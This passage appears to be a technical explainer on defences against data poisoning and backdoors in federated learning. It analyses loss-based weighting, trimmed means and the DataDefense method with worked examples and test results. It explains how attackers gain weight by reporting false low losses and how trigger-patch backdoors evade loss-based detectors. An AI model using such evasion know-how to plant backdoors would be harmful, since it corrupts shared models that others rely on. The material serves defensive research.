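The tests covered CIFAR-10 with 100 similar clients, handwritten characters from 1,039 writers, and next-character prediction for 71 speaking roles in Shakespeare. Corrupted clients had their labels shuffled at random or all changed to a single label. The table shows accuracy with half the clients corrupted:

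| Data and corruption | Loss-based weights | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 69.7% | 47.0% | 52.3% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, single label | 70.3% | 51.8% | 48.0% | 40.9% |
| Handwriting, shuffled | 81.4% | 39.7% | 42.4% | 52.0% |
| Handwriting, single label | 81.3% | 48.5% | 67.1% | 50.8% |
| Shakespeare, shuffled | 51.6% | 47.7% | 24.5% | 32.5% |
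| Shakespeare, single label | 51.7% | 41.9% | 16.1% | 23.8% |

Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. Without corruption, plain averaging reached 73.6%, 82.1% and 53.8% on the three datasets, so the loss-based weights removed most of the damage. When noise was added to the CIFAR-10 images as the corruption, all four methods in the table scored between 73% and 74%, so the noise did little damage.

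The loss-based method also came close to plain averaging on clean data, but Li and colleagues used a λ 10,000 times larger for the clean runs, which makes the weights practically equal to those of plain averaging. A defender doesn't know in advance whether there is an attack and has to choose one λ for both cases. The results therefore don't show how much the defence reduces performance when nobody attacks.

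Reweighting probably has a drawback, since the client with a loss of 2.0 might simply have photographs that are hard to recognise. Li and colleagues concede that corrupted data are hard to tell from data that are "just different" when clients vary a lot.

### When the attacker has the lowest loss

The method assumes that corrupted clients have a higher loss than honest ones under the best global model. It also relies on the clients to report their losses truthfully. Suppose the honest clients report 0.4 and 0.5 as before, and the attacker reports 0.3. The average is 0.4, and at λ/m = 1 the weights are

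- attacker: 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43
- first honest client: 0.33
- second honest client: 0.33 − 0.1 = 0.23

The attacker now has the largest weight, and it could raise that weight to 0.63 by reporting a loss of zero. With λ/m = 0.1, reporting a loss of 0.3 would be enough to give it all the weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that clients reporting false, extremely small losses would dominate the training.

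A client with a backdoor in its data may get the largest weight even if it reports its true loss. Suppose it has 1,000 photographs, 50 of which have a trigger patch and the wrong label. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss is 0.4 on the 950 other photographs and only 0.02 on the patched ones. The client's true average is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.38. If the honest clients have average losses of 0.4 and 0.5, the backdoored client again gets the largest weight, 0.38. Before the model has learned the backdoor, the patched photographs might have a loss of 2.3 each, but the client's average would still be just under 0.5. The tests used clients whose labels were all wrong or random, which is the easiest case for a method that compares average losses.

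A determined attacker would also violate the method's assumption that each attacker controls a single client and that corrupted clients don't coordinate. In the handwriting tests, accuracy stayed above 79% with 70% of clients corrupted, but Li and colleagues note that the method couldn't handle such a high share if many clients pushed towards the same wrong answer.

A server can prevent false reports by measuring the losses itself. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), a trusted server evaluates every returned model with its own loss function and uses only the best ones. This again requires the server to hold data, and a backdoored model will score well unless those data include examples like those used in the attack, as DataDefense's defence set is meant to. The method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation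 Weights* (2025) also learns the client weights but allows for attackers who send arbitrary losses.

### When plain averaging does better

When clients' data differ widely, plain averaging can be the better defence against label poisoning, as described earlier. The proof in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* rests on three conditions:

- The attackers change only labels, not inputs.
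- Their clients otherwise follow the training procedure exactly.
- The honest clients differ so much that a poisoned client's gradient is not much further from the honest average than an honest client's gradient can be.

The first two conditions limit the damage. In softmax regression, a simple kind of classifier, the norm of an example's gradient is at most twice the norm of its input vector, whatever the label. An attacker who relabels a photograph can therefore reverse its gradient but can't make it arbitrarily large. The third condition holds, for instance, if every client has examples of only one class and no two clients share a class.

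Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, A the largest such distance for a poisoned client, and δ the share of poisoned clients. The error is the average squared gradient that remains after long training, which would be zero for a model that had settled perfectly. For plain averaging it is of the order of δ²A². When A and ξ are similar, the errors compare as follows, in units of ξ² and ignoring constants:

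| Rule | Order of error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9.0 |

Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average. No rule that ignores clients' identities can improve on order δ² in this setting.

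Experiments in the same paper show how much the third condition matters. Ten clients, one of which had flipped all its labels, trained a small network on handwritten digits. The researchers varied the clients' mix of classes with the Dirichlet parameter γ, where smaller values make clients more heterogeneous. LFighter, a defence against label flipping, groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

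| γ | Plain average | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 83.1% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

Plain averaging was the best rule only in the last row. At γ = 0.1, where the clients already differ a lot, FABA and LFighter beat it by 11 points. Plain averaging compares better under weaker attacks. When the poisoned client flipped each label with a probability of 40%, it was also the best rule at γ = 0.1, with 94.2% against 92.7% for centred clipping, the next best.

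*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the result to networks without a server, where participants exchange models with their neighbours. In these networks, a weighted average can beat robust rules on highly heterogeneous data if, for example, the honest participants are not all connected to one another.

These results are a reason not to filter out clients merely for being unusual. They don't justify leaving a server undefended, because they don't cover Byzantine clients, and the theorem bounds the error on the whole task, which doesn't rule out backdoors.

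### Guessing the number of bad clients

Robust rules can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. In the same experiments at γ = 0.01, with no labels flipped, plain averaging reached 94.6% and the trimmed mean only 80.1%. The trimmed mean discards some values in every round, even when they all come from honest clients.

The number of values the trimmed mean discards depends on how many bad clients the defender expects. Suppose ten clients send updates to one parameter, where eight honest clients send 1 and two attackers send 100. If the defender expects two bad clients, the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values, and the result is 1. If the defender expects only one, the trimmed mean drops only the highest and lowest values, so one 100 remains and the result is 13.4. The attackers could make this result as large as they liked by sending larger numbers.

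Suppose all ten clients are honest, seven send 0, and three with rare data send 3. The correct average is 0.9. The trimmed mean is 0.75 if the defender expects one bad client, 0.5 if the defender expects two, and 0 if the defender expects three. In the last case, the rare data have no influence on the result.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that this pattern is general. Let n be the number of clients, f the number that are really Byzantine and f̂ the defender's guess, with f and f̂ both below n/2. If f̂ is less than f, a rule that is robust to f̂ bad clients can fail completely, and training may diverge. If f̂ is at least f, the best guarantee any such rule can offer is an error of the order of

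f̂ / (n − f − f̂) · G²

where G² measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. For n = 16 and f = 4, the fraction is 0.5 with the correct guess and 1.4 with a guess of seven. Overestimating costs little if the honest clients are similar, because G² is then small.

They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy for heterogeneous clients (γ = 0.1) and for similar ones (γ = 10):

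| Guess f̂ | No bad clients, γ = 0.1 | No bad clients, γ = 10 | Four bad clients, γ = 0.1 | Four bad clients, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When there are four bad clients, underestimating their number by one ruins the model, while overestimating it by one lowers accuracy by at most five points. A defender who is unsure should therefore guess high, but how high depends on the data. With similar clients, guessing four instead of zero lowers accuracy by 2.3 points if there is no attack and raises it by 65.8 points if there are four bad clients, so guessing four gives higher accuracy on average if the chance of such an attack is above about 3%. With heterogeneous clients, it lowers accuracy by 17.1 points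 or raises it by 44.6, so the chance has to be above about 28%.

Krum and the newer rule in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) require the same guess. FLTrust does not, because it compares each client's update with the server's. Loss-based weighting uses λ instead of the guess, so the number of clients it excludes depends on the reported losses. With honest losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and λ/m = 1, it excludes no clients.

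The break-even figures apply only to attacks that lower overall accuracy, such as the random noise in this test, because Chen and colleagues leave out backdoors.

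## Training the detector and the client weights together

FLTrust can miss a backdoor that the server's clean examples don't expose, and loss-based weighting can even give more weight to a client that has learned one. Both would work better with examples of the attack. A defence set may contain some, but they aren't identified. The server has to identify them to tell which clients have learned the attack, but it needs a global model free of the attack to do so.

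*LearnDefend* (Purohit, Das and colleagues, 2023) approaches this circular problem with alternating optimisation, which repeatedly improves one set of unknowns while holding the other fixed, then swaps them. One set is the detector's parameters, ψ, and the other is three coefficients, θ, that turn measurements of a client's model into a client weight. Purohit, Das and colleagues called the method DataDefense in the version they presented in 2024 at ECAI, a European AI conference.

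### One round of DataDefense

The server's owner supplies a defence set, the trusted examples within it, the poisoned fraction β and the number of rounds. In the trigger-patch tests, the defence set had 500 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and β was 0.2. Each round then has six steps:

1. The detector scores every example in the defence set. The server marks the highest-scoring fraction β as poisoned and treats the rest as clean.
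2. The selected clients train as usual and return their models.
3. The server runs each returned model on the defence set and measures three features of it.
4. The coefficients θ turn these features into client weights, and the weighted average of the clients' models becomes the new global model.
5. The server runs the new global model on the defence set and adjusts θ.
6. Using the same results, it adjusts ψ.

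With ten clients and 500 examples, step 3 takes 5,000 evaluations, which is little work for a server. Like any check on individual clients, this step rules out secure aggregation, but clients can't misreport their losses because the server computes them.

The owner can add examples to the defence set during training but must then adjust β. If the owner adds 50 newly discovered attack examples to the original 500, the poisoned share rises from 20% to 27%. With β still at 0.2, the server would mark 110 examples and miss at least 40 of the 150 poisoned ones.

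### How the detector scores an example

Purohit and colleagues define a poisoned example as one that has a low probability under the ordinary data and a high probability under a second distribution, which describes the attacker's targets. The first condition resembles the definition of an edge case. The second is there to exclude rare honest examples, such as a Southwest plane labelled "airplane". The server knows neither distribution, so the detector has to find a substitute for them. It compares the label that an example carries with the label that the picture seems to deserve:

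1. A feature encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers. For text, the encoder is based on the language model BERT.
2. A small network turns those numbers into a probability for each class.
3. Another small network takes these probabilities and the example's given label, and outputs a single raw number r.
4. Min-max scaling turns r into a score s between 0 and 1.

The scaling formula is

s = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

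where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest raw numbers in the whole defence set. Raw numbers of −1, 0, 1 and 4 become scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Scaling keeps the order, so it doesn't affect which examples the server marks. It also guarantees that some example scores 1, even in a defence set without any poison.

The network in step 3 does not receive the picture itself, so a plain car and a car with a trigger patch get the same score if both are labelled "bird" and have the same class probabilities. This design works well against attacks that use wrong labels, including the Southwest attack, but poorly against clean-label poisoning. When a poisoned picture of a bird is labelled "bird" and the detector correctly predicts "bird", the prediction matches the label and the network cannot distinguish the picture from an unpoisoned one.

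In the 2023 version, the server trains the encoder along with the rest of the detector. The 2024 version keeps the encoder fixed and assumes that the attack can't corrupt it. This assumption is reasonable for an encoder trained elsewhere on trusted data, but not for one copied from a global model that clients may already have poisoned.

### Fitting the first detector to the trusted examples

Before the first round, the server has only its trusted examples to learn from. It trains the detector to minimise

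Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ) + λ · (classification loss on the trusted examples)

The sum covers every pair of a trusted example i and an unmarked example j, so it is low when trusted examples score below unmarked ones. The second part trains the class probabilities from step 2 of the detector, and λ sets how much it counts.

The first part sums over every pair of one trusted and one unmarked example, but it depends only on the average score of each group. With 25 trusted and 475 unmarked examples, the sum equals the number of pairs, 11,875, multiplied by the difference between the two averages (trusted minus unmarked). ASSET's objective has the same form, with losses in place of scores. The difference reaches its minimum of −1 when every trusted example scores 0 and every unmarked one scores 1. Such a detector would be useless, since 375 of the 475 unmarked examples are clean.

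Purohit and colleagues recognise this problem and require only that the first detector be "directionally accurate", but even that may be too much to expect. In a trigger-patch test, the first marking caught 11 of the 100 poisoned examples, while marking 100 of the 500 examples at random would have caught about 20. Detection improved in later rounds, but the early client weights were based on a marking that was worse than chance.

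### From marked examples to client weights

For each returned model, the server measures

- a, its average loss on the examples marked clean
- b, its average loss on the examples marked poisoned
- d, its distance from the current global model, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their parameters

Both losses are the usual −ln p, computed with the client's model. An honest model should have a low a, because it classifies clean examples well, and a high b, because it rejects the attacker's labels. A model with the backdoor has a low b. The client's score and weight are

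score = θ₁a + θ₂b + θ₃d

weight = max(score, 0) / (sum of max(score, 0) over all clients in the round)

Take the coefficients (−1, 1, −0.1) and three clients:

| Client | a | b | d | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.5 | ½ |
| B (honest) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.5 | ½ |
| C (attacker) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The score of A is −0.4 + 3.0 − 0.1 = 2.5, and the score of C is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. All three clients do equally well on clean examples and are equally far from the global model, so neither accuracy nor distance could identify the attacker, and the scores differ only because of b. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the attacker's label, and a loss of 0.2 to about 82%.

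Like FLTrust's formula, this one does not use the size of a client's dataset. It also does not use the client's identity, so it works in a federation where the same client may never take part twice. Doubling all three coefficients doubles every score but leaves the weights unchanged, so only the coefficients' signs and relative sizes matter.

This table assumes a perfect marking. Errors in the marking blur both losses, because missed poison raises the honest clients' a and wrongly marked clean examples lower their b. To see how much this matters, let the server mark 100 of the 500 examples, and let every model have a loss of 0.4 on truly clean examples. On truly poisoned ones, the loss is 3.0 for honest models and 0.2 for the attacker's:

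| Poisoned examples among the 100 marked | Honest score | Attacker's score | Attacker's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | undefined |
| 11 | −0.39 | −0.08 | undefined |

If k of the marked examples are really poisoned, an honest client's score exceeds the attacker's by 0.035 × (k − 20). The scores are equal at k = 20, the average for random marking, so marking only slightly better than chance is enough for these coefficients to exclude the attacker. When marking is worse than chance, as in the trigger-patch test, where k was 11, the attacker has the higher score. If the distance coefficient were zero, the attacker's score in the last row would be +0.02 and the attacker would receive all the weight.

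### When every score is negative

The last two rows have no defined weights because every score is negative, so the formula divides zero by zero. Purohit and colleagues list the algorithm twice, and neither listing has a rule for this case. The 2024 version draws the three starting coefficients at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. For clients A, B and C above, the chance that all three scores start out negative is about one in three. The chance that only the attacker's score starts out positive is about one in six, and the attacker's model then replaces the global model.

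One in eight random initializations makes all three coefficients negative. Losses and distances are never negative, so every client would have a score of zero or less in every round. The function max(score, 0) is flat for negative scores, so gradient steps couldn't change the coefficients, and the defence would never start working.

Programmers often prevent division by zero by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Here, that would set every weight to zero. The formula in the paper's main text adds weighted updates to the old global model, so zero weights would leave the model unchanged. The formula in the appendix adds up the weighted models themselves, so zero weights would set every parameter of the global model to zero. The two formulas are equivalent only if the weights sum to one. An implementer could avoid most of these problems by starting from coefficients with sensible signs,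 such as (−1, 1, −0.1), and keeping the old model whenever no score is positive.

### Learning the three coefficients

The server adjusts θ to make the new global model behave well on the marked defence set. Let fᵢ be the probability that the global model gives to the label of example i. The server tries to lower

Σ over examples marked clean of −log fᵢ + Σ over examples marked poisoned of −log(1 − fᵢ)

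The first kind of term is the usual loss, which Purohit and colleagues call the clean loss. The second, the poison loss, is low when the model gives the example's label a low probability. For a Southwest plane labelled "truck", a model that predicts "frog" can have as low a poison loss as one that predicts "airplane". The model has to learn the correct class from honest clients' data. Rejecting the attacker's label amounts to choosing the right one only in a two-class task, such as telling positive from negative tweets.

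The coefficients affect this loss only through the client weights. Moving some weight to client j shifts the global model towards that client's model, and the loss changes at some rate eⱼ. A negative eⱼ means that the shift would help. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients is

(1/R) · Σ eⱼ · (aⱼ, bⱼ, dⱼ)

where the sum covers the clients with positive scores and R is the sum of those scores.

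For clients A, B and C, a poor choice of coefficients would be (1, 1, 1). The scores are then 4.4, 4.4 and 1.6, and the attacker has 15.4% of the weight. If e is −2 for each honest client, it must be +11 for the attacker, because the weighted average of the rates is always zero. The gradient is

[−2 · (0.4, 3.0, 1) − 2 · (0.4, 3.0, 1) + 11 · (0.4, 0.2, 1)] / 10.4 = (0.27, −0.94, 0.67)

A step in the opposite direction raises the second coefficient and lowers the other two, which brings them closer to the pattern (−1, 1, −0.1). With the listed step size of 0.01, the coefficients become (0.997, 1.009, 0.993), and the attacker's weight falls to 15.3%. One step achieves little in this example, so the defence has to learn over many rounds.

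Clients with zero weight don't appear in the gradient. If only one client has a positive score, its weight is 1 whatever the coefficients are, so the gradient is zero. A server that has given all the weight to one attacker therefore can't correct θ, however bad the resulting model is, until a round in which another client's score is positive.

### What the detector learns

The detector's training uses the same two losses. For each example, the server takes the poison loss of the global model minus its clean loss, multiplies the difference by the detector's score and adds up the results:

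V = Σ sᵢ · [−log(1 − fᵢ) + log fᵢ]

Purohit and colleagues justify this by assuming that the current global model is correct. A correct model has a low poison loss on a poisoned example, so the bracket is negative and a high score lowers V. On a clean example the bracket is positive, so a score of zero minimizes V.

The bracket simplifies to

log(fᵢ / (1 − fᵢ))

which statisticians call the log-odds of fᵢ. It is zero when the global model gives the label a probability of one half, positive when the probability is higher and negative when it is lower. Here are five invented examples:

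| Example | fᵢ | Clean loss | Poison loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog labelled "frog" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Truck labelled "truck" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Half-hidden frog labelled "frog" | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Southwest plane labelled "truck" (poisoned) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.51 | −0.41 |
| Car labelled "bird" (poisoned) | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |

In a training step, the gradient from each example lowers its score if the label's log-odds under the global model are positive and raises it if they are negative. The gradient's magnitude with respect to the score equals the absolute value of the log-odds, so the detector learns to rank examples by how improbable their labels are under the global model.

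Since log-odds rise whenever fᵢ rises, this ranking is the same as ranking by ordinary loss and treating high losses as suspicious. That was the simplest detector for centralised data, and it failed on triggers. A patched car that the model classifies as a "bird" with a probability of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89 and would look cleaner than any example in the table. DataDefense can do better only because it is also designed to keep the backdoor out of the global model that produces the ranking. The tests made this easier by starting from a partly trained model. If a defender adds DataDefense to a federation that is already compromised, the initial log-odds make poisoned examples look clean.

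The detector's structure adds a little protection because it has to rank samples using their predicted classes and given labels. If the global model has learned the patch, a patched car labelled "bird" pushes down the score for "looks like a car, labelled bird", while a plain car with the same label pushes it up. The detector can separate the two only by predicting something other than "car" for the patched picture. Training on trusted examples makes it harder for the detector to misclassify ordinary cars, but trusted pictures without patches can't stop it from learning how the global model responds to the patch.

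Computing log(1 − fᵢ) directly can also fail when the model is very confident, because fᵢ rounds to exactly 1 and the logarithm becomes infinite. It is safer to compute the log-odds from the model's raw class scores z, as the given label's score minus log Σ exp(z) over the other labels.

### One objective behind both steps

Although V and the loss for θ look different, they are nearly the same function. To see this, replace the detector's scores with hard markings, so that mᵢ is 1 for an example marked poisoned and 0 for one marked clean. Define

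J = Σ over examples marked clean of −log fᵢ + Σ over examples marked poisoned of −log(1 − fᵢ)

For a fixed marking, J is exactly the loss that the server lowers when it adjusts θ. For a fixed global model, changing an example from clean to poisoned replaces its clean loss with its poison loss, which adds its log-odds to J. Therefore

J = Σ over all examples of −log fᵢ + Σ mᵢ · log(fᵢ / (1 − fᵢ))

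The first sum doesn't depend on the marking, and the second is V with markings in place of scores. If the server has to mark a fixed number of examples, it minimises J by marking those with the lowest log-odds.

The five examples above show both steps at work. With β = 0.4 the server marks two of them. Say it starts by marking the half-hidden frog and the car:

| State | Marked as poisoned | J |
|---|---|---|
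| Start | half-hidden frog, car | 1.98 |
| After the detector step | Southwest plane, car | 1.37 |
| After the weight step | Southwest plane, car | 0.88 |

The detector step swaps the frog for the plane, whose log-odds are 0.61 lower, so J also falls by 0.61. The weight step then reduces the weight of the client that trained the model to classify such planes as trucks. In the last row, this lowers the probability of "truck" for the plane from 0.40 to 0.10 and raises the probability of "frog" for the half-hidden frog from 0.55 to 0.60.

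A finite defence set has only finitely many possible markings, so a procedure that fully minimised J at each step, with the clients' models held fixed, would eventually stop reducing J. But J doesn't include the true markings, so the procedure can stop at a wrong answer, as a later section explains.

### Where the real algorithm departs from J

Purohit and colleagues don't state J, and their algorithm doesn't minimise it exactly. One reason is that the detector trains on soft scores, and lowering V with them can make the marking worse. Suppose the scores in the example are 0 for the ordinary frog, 0.30 for the truck, 0.45 for the half-hidden frog, 0.50 for the plane and 1 for the car. A training step that lowers the truck's score to 0.10 and raises the half-hidden frog's to 0.55 reduces V by 0.42, mostly because the truck's score falls. But the half-hidden frog now ranks above the plane,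 so the server marks it instead of the plane, and J rises by 0.61.

Soft scores also remove β from the detector's training. If the detector could give each example any score between 0 and 1, V would be lowest with a score of 1 for every example whose label has a probability below 0.5 under the global model, and 0 for all the others. If 60 examples in a defence set of 500 fall below that threshold and β = 0.2, the server still marks 100 examples, so at least 40 must come from the other 440. A detector that minimised V would score all 440 at 0, which would make the choice among them arbitrary. In practice, the detector produces a graded ranking because its training is incomplete and similar examples get similar scores.

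Purohit and colleagues give a different reason for the min-max scaling. They argue that without it, V would be lowest if every score were zero. This is true only if the global model gives every label in the defence set, including the poisoned ones, a probability of at least one half, because a positive score on any less probable label would lower V. So scaling prevents the all-zero solution only when the global model has learned the whole attack, and it does so by forcing a score of 1 on some example. The choice that raises V least is the example with the lowest log-odds, which may well be a clean picture that is hard to recognise.

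Another departure is the added term for trusted examples. The full loss for the detector is

V + λ · (classification loss on the trusted examples)

so a training step may accept a higher V in exchange for better class predictions. The 2023 version recommends a low λ, on the grounds that moderately accurate predictions are enough. The 2024 version suggests finding λ by trial and error, using the detector's accuracy on the trusted examples. The term concerns only the predicted classes. After the initial fit, no part of the loss directly keeps the scores of trusted examples low, and neither listing exempts them from the marking. The server can therefore mark an example as poisoned although someone has checked that it is clean.

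The weight step is also much weaker than a full minimisation of J. In the main listing, the server minimises the loss at each step, but in the more detailed appendix listing it takes a single gradient step. Even a full minimisation over θ could reach only weighted averages of the models that clients returned in that round, so if all ten models have learned the backdoor, no choice of coefficients will remove it.

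Finally, the clients' models change between steps. The server fits θ to the models from one round and uses it to weight those from the next, after the clients have trained again and other clients may have replaced them. J can therefore rise between rounds even if every step lowered it. In most of the tests, an attacker took part only in every tenth round, so the other nine gave θ no direct information about how an attacker's model differs from an honest one. Purohit and colleagues' remark on convergence covers only fixed client weights, so it doesn't guarantee that this loop converges.

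### What to check before building it

Anyone implementing DataDefense from the paper has to choose between two listings that disagree, first on when to update the detector. The main listing updates it before the clients' models arrive, using the global model from the previous round. The appendix updates it at the end of the round, using the new global model, and the conference slides by Purohit and colleagues follow this order. Both listings mark the defence set with the detector from the previous round, so the marking in the main listing relies on a global model one round older than in the appendix. This should matter little unless the model is changing fast.

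The missing trusted-example term matters more. The appendix updates the detector with the gradient of V alone, without the classification loss on the trusted examples, so those examples influence only the starting detector. In later rounds the detector learns solely from the global model's log-odds, and its class predictions can drift towards the global model's predictions. The main listing includes the term in every round, which gives the detector at least one source of information that attackers can't change.

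The reported step size for the detector is also doubtful. Both versions give it as 0.001 × 0.1ᵗ. If t counts rounds, the step size is 0.0001 in round 1 and 0.00000001 in round 5, and all the step sizes from round 1 onwards add up to only 0.00011. The detector would almost stop learning within a few rounds. The clients' step size is 0.001 × 0.998ᵗ, which is still 5% of its initial value after 1,500 rounds.

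A frozen detector doesn't fit the reported behaviour. The marking depends only on the detector's parameters, so it would stay the same in every later round, yet Purohit and colleagues report that the number of poisoned examples detected rises over the rounds. Perhaps t counts something other than rounds, or the experiments used a different schedule. Their project page links to the code, where both this question and the one about the missing term can be checked. In a new implementation, counting how many markings change from one round to the next is an easy test for a frozen detector.

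## How well the joint method worked in tests

Purohit and colleagues tested DataDefense on six tasks. Three used CIFAR-10, where the attacker labelled ordinary cars "bird", cars with a coloured patch "bird", or Southwest planes "truck". In the CIFAR-100 task, the attacker labelled patched fish "baby". The other two tasks used edge-case attacks from Wang and colleagues, in which the attacker labelled handwritten sevens from historical documents "1" or tweets praising Yorgos Lanthimos "negative".

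The simulated federations had between 200 and 3,383 clients, with 10 or 30 active in each round. Training lasted 1,500 rounds, and in most tests a single attacker took part in every tenth round. The attacker used model replacement and kept its scaled update short enough to pass a length limit.

The defence set held 400 ordinary training examples, 100 of them trusted, and 100 examples of the attack. The setting β = 0.2 therefore equalled the true poisoned share. The server started from a trained model with an accuracy of 76.08% on CIFAR-10, 50.43% on CIFAR-100, 88% on digits and 75% on tweets.

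### Results against nine rivals

DataDefense had the lowest attack success rate on all six tasks. The table compares it with no defence and with the rival that had the next-lowest rate on each task.

| Task | Attack success: no defence | Best rival | DataDefense | Accuracy: no defence | Best rival | DataDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled "bird" | 27.56% | 2.34% (Bulyan) | 0.01% | 86.38% | 83.78% | 84.73% |
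| Southwest planes | 65.82% | 27.89% (SparseFed) | 15.30% | 86.02% | 84.12% | 84.49% |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 97.45% | 11.67% (SparseFed) | 2.04% | 86.07% | 84.38% | 84.47% |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 20.36% (SparseFed) | 8.34% | 63.55% | 61.23% | 63.53% |
| Handwritten sevens | 93.00% | 13.28% (SparseFed) | 4.00% | 99.39% | 99.28% | 99.37% |
| Tweets | 100% | 29.56% (SparseFed) | 3.87% | 80.00% | 79.95% | 81.34% |

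SparseFed applies only the largest changes in the combined update to the global model. Bulyan combines Krum with a form of trimmed mean.

On CIFAR-10, DataDefense lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, roughly as much as most other defenses did. Some of the others reduced attack success only by making the model less accurate. The median defense, for example, cut the success of the CIFAR-10 patch attack to 31.03%, but also lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points, to 62.16%.

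The attack test sets are small, so some of these differences rest on very few examples. CIFAR-100 had only 20 attack images, and the gap between DataDefense and SparseFed there amounts to two or three of them. The Southwest test set has 196 images but only 49 different photographs, each in four rotations. If the rotations of a photograph always get the same answer, the gap of 12.6 points has a standard error of about eight points. (This is a pessimistic estimate, because both defences faced the same photographs.)

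Some of the figures also can't be single measurements on these test sets, because they don't correspond to a whole number of test examples. This is true of all six of SparseFed's figures and three of DataDefense's, including the 0.01%. On the 196-image test set, for example, DataDefense's 15.30% and 2.04% correspond to 30 and 4 images, but SparseFed's 27.89% would be 54.7. The nine figures may be averages over several rounds or runs, in which case parts of the table compare an average with a single measurement.

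### Changing the defence set and the attack

DataDefense kept most of its advantage with a much smaller defence set. When the set had five examples, one of them poisoned, the Southwest attack succeeded 17.31% of the time, compared with 15.30% when it had 500. The patch attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2.14% of the time, and the attack on digits 9.00%. Purohit and colleagues call this reduction near-optimal, but accuracy on the Southwest task fell to 77.34%, barely above the 76.08% at the start of training. This was probably because the server had only four clean examples for judging which clients' models were good.

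More examples of the attack helped. These are the Southwest results when the researchers changed the poisoned share of a 500-example defence set and set β to match:

| Poisoned share | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.07% | 83.62% |
| 10% | 16.21% | 84.16% |
| 20% | 15.30% | 84.49% |
| 30% | 5.10% | 84.54% |
| 50% | 3.06% | 84.67% |

Even the first row, with five attack examples, is better than SparseFed's 27.89%.

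Errors among the trusted examples made little difference. When 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% of them were wrong, the patch attack succeeded on 6, 8, 6 and 4 of the 196 test images. These results suggest that differences of two or three images in these tests are noise. The run with 15% errors has the same accuracy and attack success as the main result for this task, so the main result may come from a run with 15% errors. The method's tolerance of errors is less surprising if the trusted examples influence only the starting detector, as in one of the two published listings of the algorithm.

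Larger patches were harder to stop. The standard patch measures 8 × 8 pixels on a 32 × 32 picture. Attack success rose from 2.04% at that size to 9.69% at 10 × 10, 17.86% at 12 × 12 and 19.39% at 14 × 14, which covers about a fifth of the picture. Attacks with fainter patches succeeded less often, down to 0% for the faintest.

The number of attackers mattered less. When attackers came from a fixed pool and the server picked clients at random, attack success was 2.04% with 2 attackers among the 200 clients and 0.51% with 40. A larger pool gives the server more chances to learn how attackers' models differ from honest ones, although the two success rates differ by only three images.

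Another test varied how much the clients' mixes of classes differed. After 500 rounds, the patch attack succeeded 2.08% of the time against DataDefense when clients were nearly alike and 0.15% when they differed most. Against SparseFed, the figures were 11.67% and 6.74%. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that attacks on overall accuracy did more damage against the trimmed mean when clients differed more, because malicious updates were then easier to hide. DataDefense evaluates each client's model on examples of the attack, so it depends less on honest updates being similar.

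In its first marking, the detector caught 71 of the 100 poisoned examples on the Southwest task, compared with 11 on the patch task. Detection improved over later rounds on both tasks. The patch attack still ended with the lower success rate, so a poor first marking doesn't always make the defence fail.

### A defence set made from the attack

In all these tests, the poisoned part of the defence set came from the same collection as the attacker's data. On the Southwest task, the server had photographs of the same airline's planes with the same wrong label, and on the patch tasks it had the attacker's exact patch.

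The overlap may be even greater on CIFAR-100. The attack collection held 120 pictures, 100 for the attacker's training and 20 for testing. If the defence set had its usual 100 poisoned examples, at least 80 came from the attacker's training pictures and any others were test pictures. A real administrator who expects an attack would have to guess the target, the label and the trigger. Purohit and colleagues leave to future work defence sets that don't follow the attacker's distribution.

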